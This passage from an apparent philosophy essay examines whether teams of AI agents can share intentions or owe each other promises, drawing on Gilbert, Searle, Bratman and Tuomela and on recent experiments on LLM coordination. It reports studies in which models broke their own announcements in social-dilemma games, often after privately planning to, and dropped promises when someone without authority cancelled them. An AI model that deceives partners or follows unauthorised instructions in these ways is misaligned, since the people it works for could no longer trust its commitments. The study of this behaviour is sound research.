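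B would also need the standing to make demands, and being able to write one doesn't give it that standing. An OpenAI agent received a demand to honour its promise in the July 2026 case, but a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt also makes a demand of a sort, and nobody owes it to the car to wear a belt. B would differ from the car if its word could change what A ought to do. For example, B might release A from its promise, and A would then be permitted to change the date format without warning.

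Finally, someone has to answer for a breach. José can explain himself, apologise or make it up to Marta, and he has reason to care whether she trusts him again. A can write an apology, but it probably has nothing to lose from the breach.

### Who is bound when an agent makes a promise

Most of the philosophical discussion concerns what chatbots say to people. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that a sophisticated chatbot's promises are best attributed to the chatbot itself. He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that learns from its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and the owner comes home to cold food. A technician from Amazon would find nothing wrong, because the device is supposed to make mistakes and learn from them. Amazon doesn't owe the owner dinner, yet it is hard to understand what a promise is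 if nobody owes anything as a result. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to such chatbots or accept that they don't really promise or assert anything, and he prefers the first option.

This argument gives better reason to deny that Amazon is responsible than to conclude that Alexa is. Perhaps nobody has broken a promise, and the owner just has a product that doesn't work well yet. Philip Nickel, whom Löhr quotes, explicitly allows that nobody may be responsible for what a machine says.

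Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, defends AI responsibility differently, using a condition that researchers could test. The paper argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. This commitment requires the ability to change how it thinks when its internal limits change, so that it still makes the best use of its resources. Agent A might show this ability if its context window was filling up and it found a shorter way to keep track of its promise to B. But A could be just as persistent about a goal it owed to nobody, so the condition seems to fit responsibility in general better than an obligation to B in particular.

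Critics think it makes no sense to hold a machine to a promise, and Nickel calls the idea absurd. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a language model, because it has no interests. If they are right, neither party to a promise between two such agents has interests. If A breaks its word, B's program may fail, but B's user and the customers bear the losses. Gilbert's account offers a partial reply, since on her view Marta may rebuke José for abandoning their walk even if she is better off without it. B might therefore have standing to complain even though it has no interests, but it would still be hard to see how A could answer for a breach.

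On a third view, the promise binds whoever is behind the agent. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that a language system speaks on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr agrees that this view works for purchases. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa, for example, has a contract with Amazon. Similarly, if A and B work for different companies, A's promise to warn B might bind A's company to B's. This would be practical, because a company can pay for the damage. But perhaps nobody at either company has read the messages, so on Gilbert's account the companies would have a joint commitment only if they had openly agreed to let their agents settle such matters.

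The view helps less when one person or company runs both agents, because the promise would then bind that operator to itself, and the operator could cancel it at any time. The operator may owe its customers the right dates, but A would owe B nothing. So for a team that one user starts, the view that promises bind the operator leads to the same conclusion as denying that agents can owe each other anything.

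### Commitments as records

Computer scientists have long used a notion of commitment that does not depend on settling this. A social commitment, in the sense that Munindar Singh and others developed from the 1990s, is a relation between two agents that a program can store and update. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use this form:

commitment = ⟨debtor, creditor, condition, action⟩

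The debtor owes the creditor the action once the condition holds. The creditor can release the debtor, and so can anyone whom the creditor or the operator's policy authorises. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, add timing, permissions and a test for when the work is complete. The two promises that A and B made in their messages could then look like this:

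| | A's promise to warn B | B's promise to convert old bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | A | B |
| Creditor | B | A |
| Condition | A is about to change something about dates | None |
| Action | Write to B | Convert the bookings to the new format |
| Deadline | Before A makes the change | None agreed |
| Who can release the debtor | B, or anyone whom B or the operator authorises | A, or anyone whom A or the operator authorises |

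Filling in the table shows that A and B forgot to agree when the old bookings must be ready. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, they could settle the deadline while the commitment was still a request. The debtor has no duty to do the work until it accepts the request, and a program rejects steps that don't fit the commitment's current state, such as starting work before acceptance. The record may later show that the debtor has completed the work or violated the commitment. After a violation, the agent that delegated the work closes the record and may give the job to another agent. The system scored up to 18.7 points higher than other ways of organising agents on tests that included mathematics, programming and office tasks.

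Even two complete records don't make a joint commitment, because B can release A from its promise to warn, and A can release B from converting the bookings, without asking the other. In Gilbert's account, both would have to take part in ending a joint commitment.

A record also differs from an obligation. A library's computer may list a book that a reader has already returned, or lose the entry for one that is still out, but neither error changes what the reader owes. It is less clear what remains of an agent's commitment after a context reset. When a record changes to "violated", another agent can use this information to find a replacement even if no one is entitled to complain. Nguyen and colleagues give their agents a "responsibility" score, based on how often they report failures, respond to them and overcome them, and on how much of the task they complete. This measures reliability,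 which an agent can have without owing anything to anyone.

Wei and colleagues tested whether language models can tell who has the authority to release them from a promise. In a simulated office chat, a team member asks the model to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the model promises to do it in a reply the researchers wrote in advance. Later, someone cancels the request. Without instructions about who could cancel, two of the more capable models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority over it told them to. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, carried out the request in 69% of runs even when the person who had made it cancelled it directly, sometimes after acknowledging the cancellation.

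Adding a paragraph that explained who could cancel a promise largely corrected the two more capable models' mistake. Wei and colleagues also had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. Without the explanatory paragraph, these models recorded a promise as cancelled in 42% to 85% of the runs in which someone without authority had spoken, although they still owed it, at least by the researchers' rules. With both the ledger and the paragraph, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. All of these promises were made to people, so it is unclear whether models would treat another agent as having the same authority.

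### Agents that break their word

An agent may know exactly what it has promised and still not do it, either because it can't, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines, or because it would do better by breaking its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, using nine language models and six simple games. In one game, people who share a lake decide how many fish to catch, and everyone gets nothing if they take too many. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. In most cases, the reasons they gave showed little or no sign that they recognised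 they were breaking a promise.

However, it is doubtful that these announcements were promises, or that a model would break its word by departing from one. The researchers chose the announcements, so the models had not expressed readiness for anything. Each model also played alone against described opponents and was instructed to get the best outcome for itself.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied something closer to a real promise. Groups of five agents played the same six games over ten rounds. In each round an agent made a private plan, wrote its own announcement of what it would do, read the others' announcements and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. Its instructions were again to get the best outcome for itself, and the rules set no penalty for breaking an announcement.

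How often the agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. The rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the games with the highest rates, the agents had usually written in their private plans that they would break their word. The researchers caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the choice. All three models are older than today's leading ones.

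A broken announcement need not be a betrayal, as one of the games shows. Five diners split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. If all choose the cheap dish, each scores 3 points. A diner who switches to the expensive one scores 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each, but if everyone switches, each scores 2. In groups of GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all announced the cheap dish and then chose the expensive one. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and then chose the cheap one, so they scored almost 3 points each. Claude agents all broke their word in the first round and then mostly kept it.

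These agents could lie and still have a joint commitment, since Gilbert allows people to commit themselves while secretly planning otherwise. In the dinner game, GPT-5.2 agents kept rating their trust in each other at little more than 1 out of 5, but such low scores do not show that the agents resented being let down. A commuter can have little trust in a bus that is often late without thinking that the bus owed it to her to be on time.

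Mixed groups raise a more serious difficulty for Gilbert's account. In the dinner game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents scored an average of 0.02 points, while each Claude agent scored 2.62. Llama tended to choose the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as if their words were binding, and the others chose the expensive one regardless. On Gilbert's account, the parties must openly express their readiness to be committed, and this must be common knowledge. If one model reads "I'll take the cheap dish" as a commitment and another reads the same words as a move in a game, they have no common knowledge that anyone has expressed such readiness.

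## We-intentions, the we-mode, and agents that share training instead of an agreement

Gilbert focuses on what people openly express to each other, whereas John Searle, in a 1990 paper, focused on each person's mental states. He argued that "we intend" is a basic attitude that can't be built from any combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people. If he is right, agents could act together without an agreement, as long as each had the right attitude. This matters for copies of one language model, which often behave alike without communicating.

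### Searle's basic attitude

Suppose two cooks are making a hollandaise sauce, and one stirs while the other pours. On Searle's view, the cook who stirs has a we-intention that they make the sauce, and her intention to stir derives from it. The we-intention is still a state of her own mind, since Searle rejects group minds. Butterfill compares the difference between a we-intention and an ordinary intention to the difference between a desire and an intention. Each pair consists of two kinds of attitude that can be about the same thing.

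Someone can have a we-intention even if they are wrong about the other people involved. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man believes he is helping someone push a stalled car. He can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if the other person is only stretching his calves before a run, or if the man is hallucinating and nobody is there. Searle accepts this because he thinks what people intend can't depend on whether they are right about the world. A we-intention is therefore not enough for a shared intention. If one friend intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other intends that they work in the library, each has a we-intention, but they have no shared intention. Searle doesn't explain how different people's we-intentions have to fit together to form one.

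Bratman sees no need for the new attitude. He holds that if ordinary planning can explain how small groups act together, there is a presumption against adding anything more basic. Searle would answer that ordinary planning can't explain it, and his business school example is meant to show why.

A language-model agent could easily be in the position of the man with the car. If a worker's starting message describes a teammate, the worker may write "we are converting the bookings" although the teammate never started. Searle's account of we-intentions allows for a missing teammate, but his view of minds would rule out a we-intention in a language model. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, he imagines himself in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though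 he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works on the form of symbols, not their meaning. He thought that minds depend on causal powers that brains have, and that an artificial machine with the same powers could think, but that a computer doesn't acquire them by running the right program.

Searle would therefore deny that agent A intends anything, even to edit a file, so he would not reach the question of what A and B intend together. Someone who rejects the Chinese room argument can still keep the idea of a we-intention and ask whether A has any state with the same function, which is to let A work out its own next step from what A and B are doing together.

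### The business school graduates

In 1988 Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to analyze we-intentions in terms of ordinary intentions. In their account, a member of a group has a we-intention to do something if she intends to do her part in it, believes that the conditions for success are met, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

Searle replied with a story about a graduating class at a business school who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, that people who pursue their own profit end up helping everyone. Each graduate concludes that the best way to help humanity is to be selfish in business. Each sets out to make money, intends this as his part in helping humanity, and believes that his classmates are doing the same and think the same of him. They seem to meet all of Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they don't act together, because each runs his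 business on his own.

In Searle's second version of the case, the graduates believe the same theory, but on graduation day they meet and make a pact to help humanity together by each pursuing his own profit. Their careers may be identical to those of the class without a pact, but Searle thinks they now have a collective intention, because each makes money as part of what they are doing together.

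The obvious repair is to require each graduate to intend to do his part in a cooperative activity. Searle answers that this would presuppose what the analysis was supposed to explain. A defender of Tuomela and Miller might do better to deny that graduates without a pact have parts to do, since an arrangement can give someone a part but an economic theory doesn't. This seems right about the example, though the defender then has to explain what an arrangement is without mentioning shared intention.

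### Tuomela's we-mode

Tuomela's later work no longer tries to build everything from private intentions. It gives the we-mode three marks:

- Group reason: a member acts because the group has accepted a certain goal or view as its own, and not just because she happens to favour it.
- Shared fate, which Tuomela calls the collectivity condition: the goal is achieved for one member only if it is achieved for all, because they have accepted it as the group's goal. Two strangers on a ferry also arrive together, but each wants his own arrival, and one could still get what he wants if the other fell overboard.
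- Collective commitment: the members have bound themselves to the goal as a group, and each is answerable to the others for his part.

If a person wants to help her group for private reasons, Tuomela places her in the I-mode rather than the we-mode, though in a version of the I-mode that favours the group. The graduates without a pact are at most in this position. Each wants to help humanity, but no group has accepted a plan for doing so, and none of them has to answer to his classmates if he gives up business.

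A functional reading of the we-mode would drop any requirement of consciousness and identify each mark by the difference it makes to behaviour. Suppose A's instructions are to help the team get the dates right. Halfway through, the team decides to leave the dates alone and fix a security problem. If A acts for a group reason, it switches, because its reason for working on the dates was that the team had accepted this goal. A helper in the I-mode might carry on with the dates because it has judged that they are what the team really needs. Under shared fate, A would not report success when its server was finished but B's half had failed. For collective commitment, A would have to keep to its part even when dropping that part would let it finish other work faster, and treat a complaint from B as something it had to answer.

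One good report or one well-timed switch would be weak evidence, since a line in A's instructions could produce either. A would have to keep behaving this way when its instructions, its private rewards and the team's decisions conflicted.

### Training as a shared theory

Shared training resembles the lectures on Adam Smith. Suppose two copies of a model work for different companies, and both write careful error messages because their training encouraged it. Each copy can explain that software improves for everyone if all agents do this, and that other copies probably do it too. Like the graduates, the copies share a theory and believe that others are acting on it, but they have made no pact.

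The three main accounts all imply that the copies have no shared intention. Bratman would say that neither copy intends the better software to come about through the other's intention, and that neither adjusts its plans to the other's. Gilbert would say that neither has expressed readiness to the other, so no commitment could arise. Tuomela would see two agents with similar private policies. Searle's account may leave room for a collective intention. The graduates in his example get theirs from a pact, but he treats the we-intention as a basic attitude, which doesn't rule out acquiring it in other ways. If training could make each copy write its messages as part of what "we" are doing, and if machines could have intentions at all, the copies might have matching we-intentions without a pact.

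The theory of team reasoning allows for shared intention without an agreement, because it makes shared intention depend on how each party reasons rather than on what they have said to each other.

### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

Hi-Lo is a game in which two players, say Ann and Ben, each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. For two agents with separate tasks, High could be writing dates as 2026-03-04, which also makes them sort in the right order, and Low could be writing them as 04/03/2026.

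It is hard to derive that Ann and Ben should choose High if each asks only for the best reply to what the other will do, even though it seems obvious that they should. Let p be the probability that Ben chooses High. Ann can expect 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better if p is greater than 1/3. Ben's best choice depends in the same way on what he expects Ann to do, so both choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. If Ann knows that Ben is rational, she knows only that he will give the best reply to whatever he expects of her, so she still can't work out p.

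Ann could break the circle by supposing that Ben chooses at random. Then p is 1/2, so High is worth 1 to her and Low is worth 1/2. If Ben expects Ann to think this way, he will choose High too. Cognitive hierarchy theory explains people's choices in this way. It gives the right answer, but only because someone in the chain supposes that someone else chooses without thinking.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold offer a different explanation: people can also ask "What should we do?" As Butterfill sets out the steps, Ann and Ben each take themselves to be parts of one larger agent and ascribe the same preferences to it. They rank the combinations of their two actions by those preferences, and each picks their own action from the best combination. Both choosing High ranks highest, so they both choose High, and neither has to predict the other's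 choice first. Gold and Sugden propose that the intentions people reach in this way make up a shared intention.

Bacharach thought that whether someone asks the "we" question depends on whether she identifies with the group, and that games like Hi-Lo encourage her to identify with it. Sugden adds that she has reason to do her part only if she can be confident that the others reason as a team too. A pact is one way to gain that confidence, but neither Bacharach nor Sugden requires one. The business school graduates could therefore have a shared intention without a pact if each had started from what they should all do for humanity and worked out his own part. Copies of a model could too, if their training had taught them to reason this way. This is the best case for a shared intention that comes from training alone.

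Copies also have a selfish route to High, which makes it harder to test whether they reason as a "we". If Ann and Ben are exact copies with the same information, they will choose alike. The only possible outcomes are then both High, which gives each player 2, and both Low, which gives each player 1, so a selfish player prefers High. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It is controversial, since Ann's choice doesn't cause Ben's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends it to players who are merely similar. The paper uses b for the probability that the other player would make the same change as oneself. In Hi-Lo, if both players are at Low, Ann can expect 2b from switching to High and 1 from staying. Low is therefore no longer stable once b is more than 1/2, while High is stable for any b. Two selfish players who are similar enough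 can thus settle on High without either thinking of a "we".

And copies may also both choose High out of habit, with no reasoning about the other player at all.

### How much of the agreement is habit

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies agree when they have no reason to. They put 12 open questions, such as a request to name a city, to 301 people and 16 language models. Some people could give any valid answer. Others could earn a bonus only if their answer matched another participant's, and the rest only if it differed. The models answered under all three conditions, 50 times per question, without any memory of earlier answers. Two answers to the same question agreed this often:

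| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of a model are much better than people at matching each other's answers, but they mostly agree even without trying. Trying to match raises agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Results for copies also vary widely by model. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time when any answer would do, 92% when they should match and 93% when they should differ, so their agreement looks like pure habit. Copies of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model agreed 37% of the time when any answer would do, 74% when they should match and 21% when they should differ.

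The models' choices also shifted in a way that habit can't explain. When any positive number would do, they chose the number 1 in only 5.8% of cases, and three other numbers were more popular. That share rose to 78.8% when they had to match. The models may have been looking for the number that "we" should choose, or for the number that a partner would find most obvious. Ballestero and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to tell such kinds of reasoning apart.

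Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested whether people coordinate by prediction or by team reasoning, in two experiments with participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked some participants to pick an option from a list, some to guess what another person would pick, and some to coordinate with another person. If people coordinate by prediction, as cognitive hierarchy theory holds, their choices should follow from what they expect others to pick. If they reason as a team, they may all choose an option that few would pick for its own sake, because it stands out as the solution. One experiment favoured team reasoning and the other cognitive hierarchy theory.

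Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put the same questions to more than 20 models. In their main comparison, which mixed models from several families, the models agreed more than people did when asked only to pick an option. This lead narrowed when the task was to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. When a prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the mixed group did as well as people or better. So different models can reach a common answer when told what to look for, but these results give little evidence that they choose by working out what the group should do.

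### When copies need to differ

Similarity is a handicap when two agents should do different things. A and B might both convert the old bookings, or each might leave the job to the other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 games with 13 models. In each game, all the players ran the same model and knew this. They moved once, at the same time, without communicating, and with instructions to maximise their own reward. The researchers scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

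Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a perfect score in five of seven types of two-player game. But several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently. Two identical players can't use team reasoning alone to decide who should do what, since "you convert, I test" and "I convert, you test" are equally good. They can use it to decide to toss a coin, though, and would then choose differently half the time if there are two options. The smaller models scored far below this, which showed that they were similar and weren't reasoning well as a team. In games with four to six players, where the researchers tested only the smaller models, most did worse than the equilibrium once there were three actions to choose from.

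The models can randomise. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list 100 answers and choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they were simply told to give a different answer from the other player.

Copies can also differ in what they know, as A and B do when their context windows differ. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players different professions and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four. Two of the words each fitted one profession, a third loosely fitted both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. For a nurse and a cook, the words might be "syringe", "saucepan", "gloves" and "time". If both know both professions, "gloves" is the sensible choice. If only the nurse knows the other's profession, and both players know this, she should choose "saucepan", because the cook doesn't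 know she is a nurse and so has no reason to choose "syringe". If neither knows the other's profession, "time" is best.

The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sensible choice nearly every time when at least one player knew both professions. Most of the other models made it only about 20% to 30% of the time when just one player knew both, usually because that player didn't consider what the other didn't know. When neither player knew both, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble. Some pairs matched on a word that the reasoning didn't support, which the researchers counted separately as accidental. Shared training didn't make up for different information. Team reasoning would need more than similarity here, because each player has to work out a plan that the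 other can also work out.

### Knowing that the partner is a copy

If copies coordinated by thinking about their similarity, or about themselves as a team, telling them that they are copies should help. When Ballestero and colleagues did this, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when copies should match and fell by 2 points when they should differ, but neither change was statistically significant. Models that don't write out their reasoning, however, got substantially better at differing.

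The same information did harm in another game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice can see whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which takes 5 points from the pair, or signal by leaving a light on or off, which takes none. Either player can also back out, in which case the pair gets 1 point or less. Signalling would earn 10 if they had agreed what the light means. They haven't, so a guess based on the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

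Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean a cat, which worked with its own copies but failed with other models. In one game, Gemini turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted this as the natural signal for a dog. Some agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

When the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. The agents behaved as if they shared a convention with their copies, but they had none. They were like the man who thinks that he and the jogger are pushing a car. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, though more reasoning effort helped Claude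 Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Similarity has a clearer effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, but never cooperated at 100% similarity.

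The models' written reasons are evidence against team reasoning. Another model classified these reasons and found concern for the player's own payoff throughout. References to superrationality increased with the similarity score, reaching 96% in some cases, while few reasons mentioned the welfare of both players. These models seem to have cooperated for private gain, on the assumption that a similar player would do the same, which is the I-mode in Tuomela's terms. However, the written reasons may not have produced the choices, and Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

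A lever game by Hayler and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to Hi-Lo. Two agents succeed if they choose the same lever. One lever has a payoff of 1.01, and another has a lower payoff but is marked with a big red arrow. Each model wrote a program to play for it. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. This doesn't show that Claude failed to reason as a team, because the payoffs differ so little that a team might do better with the arrow if its members were slightly more likely to notice it.

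None of these experiments distinguishes team reasoning from every alternative explanation. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish habit from a response to incentives, and Kundu and colleagues provide some evidence that the response is often selfish. A better test would vary similarity and team membership independently. A player who reasons as a team should cooperate with a very different model that is on its team and also reasons this way, but have no special reason to cooperate with a copy of itself that is working for a rival. A superrational player should cooperate with the copy and have no special reason to cooperate with the different model.

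Hayler and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles the graduates' pact. They propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and give it to all their agents. In their own version, they warn against relying on arbitrary conventions, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With this text in the prompt, models that had failed with the cat and the dog removed the wall consistently. But the text also made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention as they went along. Any pact here is between the developers, since the agents only read the text, as the graduates had read Adam Smith.

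## The view that AI agents only coordinate

The planning, joint commitment and we-mode accounts each set conditions that a team of AI agents might meet. A sceptic thinks we have no reason to suppose that any team meets them. On this view, each agent pursues its own assigned task and treats the other agents' output as part of its environment. Their work may fit together very well, but they are only coordinating, and shared intention adds nothing to the explanation of what they do.

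The sceptic can say this even about the version of the booking system in which A and B exchange messages. B's offer to convert the old bookings and the report of a failed test both reach A as text in its context window, and A takes account of them because they affect whether its own part will work. The sceptic has to deny only that A aims at anything beyond its own task. Whether A has goals or even intentions is a separate dispute.

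The sceptic uses against Bratman the same argument he used against Searle's we-intentions. If A's and B's separate tasks explain everything they do, there is a presumption against also attributing to them intentions about what they do together. The argument depends on a simpler explanation that works, and sceptics can draw on two, stigmergy and equilibrium play.

### Stigmergy and equilibrium play

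Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea in 1959 to explain how insects coordinate. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) explains that one insect's work leaves a trace in the environment, which stimulates further work by the same insect or by others. For example, a termite drops a pellet of mud where it finds other pellets, and a pillar rises. The termites do their jobs in the right order without needing a plan of the nest or contact with one another. Heylighen adds that it does not matter who made a mark or who perceives it. An agent team's task list can work this way, since an agent that finds one task marked as completed can start the next without knowing which agent completed it.

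Stigmergy explains how B might come to use A's date format, and game theory explains why neither of them then changes it. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow describes the simplest creature to which the game-theoretic explanation applies. It has beliefs and desires, but no idea of other creatures' minds and no desires about what they do. Like Bratman's Stranger and the friends beside him, two such creatures can be in equilibrium, as long as each has correct beliefs about what the other is doing. Drivers who keep to the right are in equilibrium, but so are two prisoners who betray each other, which is why Asarnow considers equilibrium far from shared agency.

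### The Tampere experiment

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model agents can coordinate through traces alone. In each run, four copies of a model each received a short arithmetic task. Two could solve theirs alone, while the other two each had half of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to multiply the sum of the digits of 861298 (34) by a number called C_A, which it did not have. Another agent had the digits that add up to C_A (39) but lacked the 34. The right answer for both was 1326.

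Each agent could list, read and write entries in a store, which its prompt described as a place to save intermediate results. All four agents used the same store, but no prompt mentioned this or the other agents, and the entries did not show who had written them. Each prompt also included instructions to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting".

In this run, all the agents first listed the entries and found none. Each then saved its own result. The two agents that each had half of a calculation listed the entries again, found the missing half under the name their task had given it, read it and submitted 1326. The other two agents happened to save different answers under the same name. One of them read back the other's answer, 77, decided the stored value was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

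A second researcher rebuilt the system from a written protocol without seeing the original. In November 2026 the team ran follow-up tests on both versions, with 50 runs for each condition. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-6-astra as numbers of runs, first for the original version and then for the rebuilt one. "The pair" are the two agents that each have half of a calculation.

| Store | Told to check again | At least one of the pair saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly |
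|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | No | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The prompts for shared and private stores were identical, so the sharing alone accounts for the joint successes. The instruction to check again mattered almost as much. Every agent in the pair looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner typically wrote to it one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 such agents in the first version and 97 in the second looked again after the partner had written, compared with none without it. The instruction had a smaller effect on gpt-5.4-mini in the first version and no clear effect in the second.

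Models also differed in whether they saved anything. In 100 runs of the first version of the main study, gemini-3.7-flash never saved its half, so its partner had nothing to find. But when the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, both agents answered correctly in every run. Across both versions of the main study, a list showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 runs, and an agent read another's entry in 493 of them.

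Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that the agents used each other's results, but not that any agent wrote in order to be read. gpt-6-astra saved its half about as often when the store was private as when it was shared, which is what someone keeping notes would do. The researchers acknowledge that no agent could tell whether its store was shared, so the similar rates don't show that any agent considered sending a signal and decided against it. The agents' written reasoning supports the sceptic a little more. In the first version of the main study, 381 agents with half a calculation read another agent's entry. Only 21 of them mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of the 21 was a gpt-6-astra agent. All but one of the 21 did so before seeing another agent's entry, so they must have been guessing from the task.

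This is almost pure stigmergy. The agents lack even the correct belief, which Asarnow's simplest creature has, that another creature is acting. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can solve a joint problem without a shared intention. But it supports the sceptic only to a degree, because the researchers withheld all information about partners, which made a shared intention almost impossible. Agents in a team like A and B's have each other's names and messages in their context windows, and may treat a partner differently from a file.

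### Following the majority

Large groups of agents can also reach agreement without any instruction to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless labels, such as k and z. Each group started evenly divided. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it which label each of the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

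Let m be the share of the group that supports the first label minus the share that supports the second. The probability that the next agent supports the first label is then roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first label, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it supports the first label with a probability of 60%, which is just that label's present share, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77% and the majority does tend to grow. A lasting majority therefore requires a β above 1. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2 for 50 agents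 and 3.5 for 1,000.

The formula fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limited full agreement to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may have different limits.

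Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the way most of the others do. Nobody thinks the atoms share an intention to line up, and the sceptic sees no more reason to attribute a shared intention to the agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction between language models sometimes overturns their individual preferences, so a group can end up with something its members would not have chosen alone. For the sceptic, this is not evidence of a shared intention, because drivers can also produce a traffic jam that none of them wants and that they did not intend as a group.

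The comparison with magnets is weaker evidence against shared intention than it seems, because the formula describes how often an agent joins the majority but not why. The University of Konstanz's press release about the published study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, starts with a large group of people trying to agree on a restaurant. If each of them intends that they all eat together, each has a reason to switch to the most popular restaurant, and their choices might follow a similar curve.

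### Whether the argument also applies to people

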